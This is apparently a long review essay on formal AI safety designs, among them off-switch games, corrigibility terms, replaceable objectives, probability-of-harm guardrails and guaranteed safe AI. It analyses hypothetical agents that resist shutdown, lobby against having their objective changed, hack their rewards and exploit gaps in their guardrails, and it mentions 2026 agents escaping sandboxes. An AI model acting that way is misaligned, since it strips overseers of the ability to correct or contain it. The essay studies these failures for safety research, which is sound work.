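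An agent is sometimes right to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that, when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. To do so, the robot needs a good model of those preferences.

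In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes this trade-off between deference and usefulness.

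In the model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that could learn about the objective another way might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself. For example, the household robot could lock the attic door and learn what the owner wants by reading the owner's diary.

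### When the robot is uncertain about the wrong things

The theorem assumes that the robot's hypotheses include the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they don't. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's objective while trying to serve it.)

In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and advises the robot. But in one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot treats the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain, but both values are higher than 1, so it chooses the risky action whichever value the human says is correct.

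In 5 per cent of games, the robot has the sign error and the risky action is really worth −50, which lowers the average value by 2.5. Even if the human always gives perfect advice, the average value of the game is −1.05. Letting the human advise the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

The self-driving car could fail in the same way. Suppose it is uncertain how much its passengers mind delays, but none of its hypotheses gives any weight to cyclists. If a passenger shouts at it to stop on route C, the car will conclude that the passenger has made a mistake.

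One reply is that the robot should also doubt its own code. In Carey's game, a little doubt would be enough to make the faulty robot take the human's advice. Suppose the robot assigns a 10 per cent probability to a sign error, and expects the human to choose her advice at random one time in 100. If she then advises the safe action, the probability of a sign error rises to about 92 per cent.

Carey argues that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including its prior, its discount factor and the way it classifies actions. Exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, so programmers would have to use approximations, which might contain errors of their own. For example, a robot's software might treat two different actions as one and always carry out the worse of the two, even if the robot could predict the human's choices perfectly.

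### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues set out formal conditions for this in 2015. In Nayebi's paraphrase, a corrigible agent:

1. shuts down when people ask it to;
2. has no incentive to prevent them from asking;
3. has no incentive to cause its own shutdown;
4. creates only sub-agents and successors that also obey shutdown commands;
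5. otherwise pursues its normal objective.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Carey first makes the robot shut down whenever the human orders it to. The human can then advise the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, which raises the game's average value to 0.9. But the faulty robot avoids the state in which the button works if it can, which violates the second condition.

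A large reward for shutting down would remove this incentive, but then working robots would shut themselves down too, violating the third. Utility indifference is a subtler remedy that gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would otherwise have expected to receive. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain, for example because the button contains useful parts.

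Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on a small, verified module rather than on a flawless prior and reward function. The rest of the system would also need an incentive to keep the module, even if much of the code outside the module was wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

### Safety terms with priority over the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that defers, however certain it is, because its objective rewards deferring. In each round, the agent can act, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms.

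| Term | What the agent gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it has told people is true, −1 otherwise |
| Caution | A penalty for changing a list of other quantities, compared with doing nothing |
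| Task | The usefulness of the result, from −B to B |

The weights α₁ to α₅ fall steeply enough to give the safety terms strict priority over the task. For example, if B is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, acting without approval lowers the deference term by 2 and so lowers the weighted total by 20. The agent could gain at most 2 × 6 + 5 + 2 × 1 = 19 from the truthfulness, caution and task terms together.

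Under Nayebi's single-round theorem, an agent following any optimal policy for this objective waits for approval whenever it can, keeps the switch working, tells no lies and incurs no caution penalty. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible.

If Carey's sign error is in the task term, and the term stays between −B and B, an agent with this design still waits for approval, and the human can refuse. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it waits even when the human often makes mistakes. However, somebody has to approve every action, and Carey points out that deferring at every opportunity undermines the reason for giving a system autonomy.

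Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a corrigible agent may do more harm than good. To show that the agent benefits people on average, he adds two premises. The human must switch the agent off whenever the available information makes that the better choice in expectation, and switching it off at the start must not be harmful on average. The guarantee therefore relies largely on the human's judgement instead of a correct objective, and the agent will get approval to cause any harm the human doesn't recognise.

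The safety terms need correct definitions too. In the formal game, waiting and acting are separate moves, but an agent that works through messages can change the world while asking for permission. The truthfulness term penalises false statements, so an agent that tells its overseer nothing incurs no penalty. The caution term needs a suitable list of quantities and a correct prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The guarantee that the agent will incur no caution penalty also seems to require either that a harmless plan exists or that the overseer refuses harmful ones. If the only plan is to demolish a building and the overseer approves it, the agent will carry it out.

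### Errors in the safety terms

A system that learns these terms from data will get them slightly wrong. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the probability of acting without approval, lying or incurring a caution penalty is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, and a minimum caution penalty of 0.5 for any breach, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 16 per cent.

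The model error in this formula is the largest error in the total score over all possible histories. The paper's abstract describes terms learned to a small mean squared error, which is an average and can be small even when the largest error is not. If the learned deference term scores one unfamiliar way of acting as waiting, the total is wrong by 20 in that case. The bound on the probability then exceeds 250, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Larger weights don't help, just as a larger penalty didn't help the car whose designers forgot cyclists.

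A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create sub-agents, as long as the sub-agents inherit the same five terms. The bound on failure grows in proportion to the errors, but its conditions are very restrictive. In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, three safety margins must each exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

One of these margins is always smaller than α₄, and the rules for the weights make the sum in brackets larger than 4.5α₄. All the conditions can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, that is, if γ is below 0.1. Anything two rounds away then counts for less than 1 per cent of its value.

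The bound also multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. If γ is below 0.1, this sum exceeds a billion after ten rounds. The theorem's guarantee of net benefit is weaker still, because it requires even the worst safe round to have a task value of at least B, the highest value any round can have.

The existing proof covers only extremely short-sighted agents over very few rounds, unless the errors are tiny. These limits don't show that the agent would misbehave. It can earn the full deference reward in every round by waiting, whatever happened earlier, so a better proof might allow a larger γ.

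Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. No program can decide for every such agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In the 2025 version, Nayebi writes that the remaining challenge is to learn the terms accurately, so the risk of reward hacking now depends on data coverage and the quality of evaluation. That seems right, because people still have to specify the five terms, although this is much less than specifying everything they value.

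### An objective that people can replace

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, assumes that the first objective will have loopholes and gives people an input terminal for replacing it. But an agent may try to influence the replacement.

In Holtman's simulation, an agent runs a factory that can build ten cars per step. At first it earns 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one, so it builds petrol cars and earns 20 per step. After six steps, people decide to penalise petrol cars, which reduces its best income to 10 per step. An ordinary agent can delay the penalty by building one fewer petrol car and using the resources it saves to lobby. Each step of lobbying reduces its income by 2 and each step of delay adds about 10, so lobbying increases its total income unless it has very little effect. With enough lobbying power, the agent prevents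 the penalty permanently.

Holtman adds a balancing term, a more careful form of utility indifference. When the objective changes, the agent receives the value it expected under the old objective minus the value it expects under the new one. The agent therefore gains nothing by delaying the change. In the simulation, it did not lobby at any of the eight levels of lobbying power.

Holtman proves that this agent always acts as if its current objective will never change. It therefore has no reason to resist an update or to protect the terminal. Holtman lists concerns that an agent might dismantle the terminal for spare parts or build sub-agents without one. A second theorem shows that the agent is indifferent to who controls future updates if the terminal works and is properly isolated. Holtman found it "surprisingly difficult" to translate the mathematical condition for isolation back into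 unambiguous language.

Holtman notes that these proofs concern only the agent's behaviour, and that the world can still become less safe if people install a bad objective. People also may not survive the discovery of a loophole long enough to close it. He therefore presents the terminal as one of several safety layers, whose causes of failure should differ.

### Bounding the probability of harm

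Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail that rejects an action if it is too likely to cause harm, when nobody knows the true probability. The system has a collection of theories about the world. Each theory predicts observations and gives a probability of harm for every action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. At some point, its assessment of a proposed action might look like this:

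| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 3.6 per cent, but if theory C is true, the chance is 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest prediction among the theories that are sufficiently plausible. They start with the most probable theory and work down, keeping each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α at 0.1, they keep A and B and the estimate is 2 per cent, while lowering α to 0.01 also keeps C and raises the estimate to 60 per cent.

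They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is at least the true chance of harm for every action at every time. Because the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its probability never rises on average, so the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise, its probability stays above α, so the true theory remains on the list and the highest prediction is at least as high as the true theory's.

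The lower the prior probability of the true theory, the smaller α must be for the guarantee to hold. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.01 if the prior is 20 per cent, but below one in 20 million if the prior is one in a million. With α that small, the system keeps many implausible theories, and almost any action will look dangerous under one of them. Designers also don't know which theory is true, so they can't look up the prior they gave it.

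Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories. A 10 per cent chance of an explosion per action becomes about a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion over 25 actions.

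### What counts as harm in the model

The theorem treats harm as a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on the theory. Designers don't have to write a formal rule for it, and the theories can include different interpretations of a safety rule in ordinary language. But the system needs a source of information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The true theory, including the right account of harm, also needs a prior probability above zero. If every theory includes injuries to pedestrians as harm but none includes injuries to cyclists, route C will count as harmless under all of them.

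Data can't always show what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm happens with a theory of when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are correct, so correct data can't favour either. If somebody tampers with the records, the new data will favour the wrong theory. With a low enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the first tampering, so it can block that tampering in advance if tampering is harm under the true theory.

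Any practical version would have to approximate these calculations with a trained network. Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in the network's estimates.

### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. They choose the theory whose probability, multiplied by its predicted chance of harm, is highest. After enough observations, this theory never understates the true risk. The theorem doesn't say how many observations are enough, so it can't be used to tell when the protection starts.

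A guarantee of this kind is asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of unlimited time or data. In a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argues that it may be hard to prove anything stronger. An agent that correctly learns people's values from evidence would presumably conclude, after some sequence of observations, that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive probability that they will write exactly this sequence. The probability that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1. But in the long run, the agent can learn how often bits flip and allow for these errors.

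Cohen accepts the risk from cosmic rays and uses them only to ask what designers should try to prove. Commenters suggested a bound guaranteeing that, with high probability, the agent is nearly optimal by a given time. One pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent hands control to an advisor when it isn't sure that an action is safe. That method gives guarantees for finite time, but assumes that the advisor rarely or never makes irreversible mistakes.

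A limit on an agent's lifetime probability of failure seems a more useful target than asymptotic safety, because an asymptotically safe agent could still cause a catastrophe in its first week. A lifetime failure probability of one in a trillion would satisfy most people.

### Pessimism about anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes an agent that maximises expected reward under a prior that includes every computable environment. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it believes that trying something new could improve them only slightly but could make them much worse. Mentors, who may be people or other programs, sometimes take over from the optimising policy.

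If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a q of 0.2 per cent is enough to make the mentor take over.

The safety theorem covers even events that nobody has listed, provided they haven't happened yet and a short program can recognise them. For any such event, the agent's prior includes worlds in which the event makes everything terrible from then on, and past data can't rule these worlds out. If L is large enough for a program of that length, the agent hands over to a mentor before it would cause the event, so the optimising policy is never the first to cause it. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, mentors would have to cause the event at least 36 times before the optimising policy could.

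This is an advantage over a list of hazards, because it doesn't depend on the designers remembering cyclists. But each extra bit in the description doubles the L that the theorem requires. Although "strikes a cyclist" is short in English, a program that recognises it from camera images might take a megabyte, or about 8 million bits. L would then have to be more than 2 to the power of 8 million, and an agent that pessimistic would leave almost every decision to its mentors.

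The agent also hands over to its mentors at random times to learn from them, less often as it gains experience. A second theorem bounds its regret, the amount by which it does worse than the best mentor. Over T steps, the number on which it is noticeably worse grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so their share of the total shrinks towards zero, though this can take a very long time. With γ at 0.99 and the paper's schedule, mentors would still act on about 70 per cent of steps around the millionth, and 26 per cent around the billionth, from random handovers alone. The regret bound also grows with the square of L. With L at 999, it is uninformative until after more than 10²⁰ steps, although the agent may learn much faster.

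The safety guarantee then depends on the mentors. They must always know a safe action and never cause a catastrophe themselves, though they don't have to recognise every catastrophe. These requirements are hard to meet because the mentors take over in situations that the optimising policy has created. Even a careful driver can't stop in time if they take the wheel just before a flooded ford.

The paper also acknowledges that the agent isn't computable and that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. The optimising policy may never achieve a result that is simple to describe but beyond the ability of every mentor. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its pessimism, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

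### What replaces the correct objective

| Design | What must be right | Who supplies it | Easier than writing the full objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | The robot's range of hypotheses about people's values, and its model of their mistakes | Designers, and the people whose behaviour it learns from | Somewhat: designers needn't know which hypothesis is true, but they must include it |
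| Nayebi's safety terms | Definitions of waiting, a working switch, truth and caution, and sound decisions by the overseer | Designers and the overseer | Yes for machines with clearly separate actions, but much less so for agents that act through messages |
| Holtman's terminal | A working, isolated terminal, and good corrections | Engineers, and whoever may use the terminal | Yes, if people survive the early mistakes and notice them |
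| Bengio and colleagues' guardrail | Enough prior weight on the true theory, including what counts as harm, and sound information about harm | Designers, and whoever records or labels harm | Yes where people recognise harm when they see it, but not where it is delayed or hidden |
| Golden Handcuffs | Mentors who never cause a catastrophe, even in situations they didn't create | Whoever chooses or trains the mentors | Usually, for tasks that trusted mentors can already do |

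## Two research programmes that rely on such guarantees: objective-driven AI and guaranteed safe AI

The designs in the previous section are meant to rely on something easier to supply than a correct objective. Two larger research programmes keep the written safety terms and try to make them trustworthy. Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher, wants to build agents that can act only by minimising a cost within guardrails. Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI accept any kind of agent, but want a proof that its behaviour meets a safety specification.

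### An agent built around its cost function

As described earlier, LeCun's agent plans with a world model and minimises a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trained critic's estimate of future cost. He also wants guardrails. One way to write the resulting problem is

minimise (task cost + intrinsic cost + critic's estimate), subject to gᵢ ≤ 0 for every guardrail i.

Each gᵢ depends on the states that the world model predicts, and is positive if the plan breaks guardrail i. LeCun says that the agent must obey the guardrails, which fits constraints better than penalties added to the cost.

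LeCun puts most of his effort into the world model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes an encoder that turns observations into an abstract representation, leaving out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this abstraction with the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the positions of its molecules. A second network predicts the next representation from the current one and an imagined action. The agent can then search for actions that lead to a desired state.

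A guardrail can depend only on what the representation contains. If the encoder discards the flicker of a warning lamp as noise, no guardrail can make a factory robot stop for it. LeCun expects the higher layers of such a model to drop detail so that they can predict further ahead, which would make this problem worse for long-range planning.

His account of curiosity raises another difficulty. He thinks future systems should estimate how reliable their own predictions are. When they are unsure what an action would do, they should try it, observe the result and correct the model. His example is eight-month-old babies in highchairs, who throw toys on the floor to learn about gravity. This is a much worse way to learn about an unfamiliar valve in a chemical plant. The guardrails are supposed to block dangerous experiments, but they rely on the world model's predictions, which are poor in the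 situations where the agent experiments.

### What LeCun claims

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. In a reply reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun disagreed completely and argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wants systems that can "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them" and must also obey safety guardrails.

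The blog's copy is second-hand, but LeCun had said much the same in an interview while he was at Meta. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he describes hard-wiring the objectives so that, "by construction", the system cannot break its guardrails. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are safe by design rather than through fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to adjust a language model's behaviour.

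The contrast with fine-tuning is the best part of LeCun's case. Developers can fine-tune a language model on many questions, but people will always ask others. An unusual prompt may therefore get a dangerous answer from a model that refuses the same request in ordinary words. In LeCun's design, every action must come from a search that applies the guardrails, whatever the prompt. He and Bengio agree that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but LeCun thinks this is because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

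To conclude that such an agent is safe, we need these premises:

1. Every action comes from the planner.
2. Nothing the agent does or learns can change what the guardrails mean.
3. The world model predicts every violation of a guardrail.
4. The guardrails forbid everything that people would find unacceptable.

LeCun weakens the last premise. He claims only that engineers can find and correct mistakes in the guardrails before one causes a catastrophe, not that they will write perfect guardrails at the first attempt.

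The premise about the planner looks achievable, because checking whether a plan breaks a guardrail is usually much easier than finding the best plan. LeCun points out that most interesting search problems are intractable, so the agent will seldom find the best plan, but a mediocre plan that passes the check is still permitted. The agent also needs something safe to do when no plan passes in time.

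Keeping the guardrails fixed takes more than storing them in memory the agent can't overwrite. Suppose a guardrail reads the third number in the representation, which stands for the distance to the nearest person. If the encoder keeps learning, that number may come to stand for something else. The guardrail's code would be the same, but the guardrail would no longer protect anybody. Designers could freeze the encoder, but the agent would then stop learning new ways to describe what it observes.

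### Laws and airliners

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people have made it out to be, because it is somewhat similar to designing laws for people. Legislators do write useful laws without a complete theory of human values, but they write them for people who already understand what the laws are for and mostly don't want to hurt anyone. An agent that can only pursue its goal within its guardrails is more like a company that aims only to pay as little tax as the wording of the law allows. Laws also rely on judges to interpret unclear cases and on parliaments to close loopholes after somebody has used them.

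LeCun also compares AI to aviation. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, and he thinks it naive to declare AI unsafe before anybody has a good design for a superintelligent system. Nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested jet, and he expects AI developers to be just as sensible. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of another of his talks, mentions regulation as well as engineering in the same comparison.

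TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during this process of trial and error. The process still worked, so the deaths don't refute LeCun. It worked because a crash destroyed one aircraft and left investigators free to study the wreck and ground the others. Agents with limited powers could improve in the same way. But if an error appears only when an agent becomes capable enough to find a new kind of plan, tests of weaker agents would not reveal it. LeCun and his critics disagree mainly about whether small failures will reveal the important errors first.

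LeCun has kept to his position since agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. He told Fortune that the rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The interview is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In September he had told students in Paris that language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). In Seoul on 12 October he argued that the incidents mainly exposed defects in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*).

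A flaw in the sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked anything. The incidents also give one reason to doubt LeCun's optimism. Skilled engineers failed to keep an agent inside a sandbox, which is a short and fairly clear requirement, and the guardrails of a general-purpose agent would be longer and much less clear.

### Whether anybody can write the intrinsic cost

Some AI safety researchers think the difficulty starts with the intrinsic cost, before any guardrails are added. LeCun has suggested that this cost could include hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent with any of these has a reason to resist people who want to switch it off, limit its resources or keep it away from something interesting. Removing them wouldn't help much, because almost any fixed goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

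LeCun responds to fears of domination by arguing that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate. In the TIME interview he says that this desire evolved in social species, and that orangutans are clever but don't want to rule anybody. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence by itself creates ambition, but it doesn't answer the argument about solar cells, in which the agent resists people only because it needs to stay on to finish its task.

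Designers could add a term to the cost function that makes the agent care about people, but nobody knows how to write one that works. They might ask people to rate videos of human behaviour, train a network to predict the ratings, and freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost. The planner would then search for whatever the network scores best. A robot might get a better score by taping photographs of smiling people over its camera than by being kind to anyone. The critic has a similar weakness, because it estimates future costs in situations unlike any in its training, and the planner favours plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

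Learned guardrails can fail in this way too. Suppose 200 of the available plans are dangerous, and all of them cost less than any safe plan because they are shortcuts. If a learned guardrail independently catches each dangerous plan with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent,

and a planner that compares all the plans will choose one that got through. "By construction" is then true only in the sense that the agent never chooses a plan its guardrail has rejected.

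Besides hunger, pain and curiosity, people have motives such as kindness and respect for rules, and neuroscientists can't yet say how the brain produces them. Supporters of the design therefore can't assume that an agent with hunger, pain and curiosity would be a decent colleague just because most people are. LeCun's comparison with laws doesn't solve this problem, since laws restrain people who already have motives like kindness.

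### Costs that cannot fall below zero

Another argument for minimising costs is that a cost can have a lower limit of zero, while a reward might grow for ever. Once its cost reached zero, an agent would supposedly have no reason to do more.

This depends on whether the agent can reach the limit. Suppose a factory agent earns a reward of n for building n cars. If we replace that reward with a cost of 1/(1 + n), the cost has a lower limit of zero that the agent can never reach. The cost is 0.1 after nine cars, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999, so the agent always prefers to build one more.

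The bound changes how the agent treats gambles. Under the reward, an even chance of 0 or 99 cars has an expected value of 49.5, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed nine. Under the cost, the gamble has an expected cost of 0.505 and the nine cars have a cost of 0.1, so the agent prefers the nine. This makes the agent more careful about failing at its task, but not about harming people. The self-driving car that struck a cyclist had a stated cost of 7 minutes, and it would have done the same thing if that cost had been guaranteed never to fall below zero.

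A lower limit on cost is more useful if the agent can reach it. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to have a bounded level of satisfaction, so that a system can satisfy them completely and has nothing further to optimise. Whether it can do so depends on how the requirement is worded. If a robot's cost is its probability of failing to deliver a parcel, it always has a reason to reduce that risk further, say from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, perhaps by blocking a corridor to keep everyone else out of its way. It would have no reason to do this if the requirement were a risk of at most one in 1,000.

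### Bengio's alternative

Bengio's proposal is less opposed to LeCun's than their exchange suggests. In January 2026 he said his new research had made him more optimistic by "a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He later argued on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if developers can train an AI to be honest, they can get safety from that honesty, and that training an honest AI requires a different training objective.

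His predictor does have an objective, in the sense that developers train it to minimise an error, and LeCun is right that training needs one. But the objective concerns the accuracy of the predictor's statements, not the state of the world. A weather forecaster paid for accuracy, for example, has no reason to prefer sunshine. This separation weakens when forecasts affect events, because a forecaster could then improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

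Bengio also conceded to the podcast's host, Wiblin, that he could have explained himself better. He had concentrated on predictors without goals, while companies and their customers want agents with goals. In the short term, he proposes using such a predictor to improve the guardrails around agents that nobody fully trusts.

In LeCun's terms, this predictor would supply one of the gᵢ, which would rule out plans that are too likely to cause harm. LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether to trust the agent behind the guardrail and whether it needs its own hard-wired objectives. Both approaches need a correct account of harm, and Bengio's bounds on the probability of harm assume that the system has a source of information about harm.

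### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio also joined Dalrymple and 15 others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes proving that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. Developers could produce the agent by any method, and nobody would have to understand its inner workings, as long as a verifier could establish what it will do.

They turn to proofs because testing gives weak guarantees. In their example, a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. Even this overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. To rule out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. And if other drivers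 start to behave more aggressively, the car's earlier record no longer predicts its failure rate well.

They also appeal to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a fair argument for theory, though the Quebec Bridge shows that engineers also have to put the right numbers into it.

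Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Limiting the requirement to relevant effects is sensible, since no model can cover everything, but it means that a mistake in the specification can allow a matching gap in the world model. For example, if the specification omits injuries to cyclists, a world model without cyclists meets the definition, and the proof will not reveal either omission.

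### Where the specifications would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are easy to state. At level 5, AI systems assemble specifications from parts, and people audit every part. At level 7, the specification encodes everything that humans might want in every context.

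They treat these methods as research directions and are frank about the problems:

- Learning a specification from data often leaves several candidates that fit equally well, even with unlimited data. The learned result is also usually hard for people to inspect.
- A deliberately cautious rule might require that the system has no incentive to influence the outside world. Such rules can be sufficient for safety, but they also exclude a lot of useful work.
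- Designers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. It is hard to define correct recognition of a pedestrian in a camera image, but easier to define a collision.
- AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree.

The last of these suggestions looks especially promising, because comparing independently written specifications exposed most of the faulty ones in the audit of CLEVER. However, this method can't reveal an omission that all the specifications share.

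Designers can also use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks its rules by priority. While the car drives, monitors check whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and enforces a smaller set of core rules. This is better than a proof that stops applying when the weather changes, but the designers still have to choose the core rules and know which assumptions to monitor.

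Their other examples show how much the difficulty varies. For translating a program into another programming language, the specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and be free of certain security flaws, which comes close to something engineers can formalise. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but this phrase only states what a specification would have to achieve.

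### Objections to proofs about the world

Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too.

This second reply seems hasty. An agent can be dangerous if it has an accurate model of one plan that works, but a safety proof requires a model that covers every plan the agent could carry out. The agent's model may also be a neural network that people can't audit.

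People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe under all of them, without assigning probabilities. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but the set has to be small enough for a proof to exist. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour needs more than four metres to stop, even if it starts braking immediately and slows at 8 m/s². If the model allows a pedestrian to jump out two metres ahead, no proof can rule out a collision at that speed. The designers can exclude such jumps from the model, but that assumes pedestrians never make them, and eventually one will.

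Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough for a guarantee, because whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to learn from data. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, have proposed extending proofs down to the hardware, with sensors and chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. This would make attacks harder, but somebody would still have to make sure that the installed device is the one the proof describes.

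### ARIA's change of plan

The largest project described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared. It started in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027. Its original thesis was that powerful AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped that demonstrating this would build a consensus that such AI should be used only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

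In May 2026 they revised the plan. Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning AI models into tools for writing and checking proofs. An early international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

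The new plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Fleets of AI agents would search for proofs and a small, trusted program would check them, so people wouldn't need to trust the agents. For a neural network that controls a power grid, an agent might train a second network to act as a certificate, similar to a control barrier function, and the checker could verify that the certificate is valid.

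Anyone relying on such guarantees would need to trust the specifications. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people state what they want and show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another part studies how the people affected by a system could deliberate about acceptable risks, and how to combine their preferences when they disagree. This work will have succeeded if the specifications are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

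This is a demanding goal, and even specifications that look simple can be ambiguous. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Before an AI system takes over a power grid, doing nothing means leaving the human operators in charge. A year later the operators may have gone, and doing nothing might cause a blackout within minutes. Almost any behaviour looks safe compared with that, so somebody has to decide which baseline the specification means.

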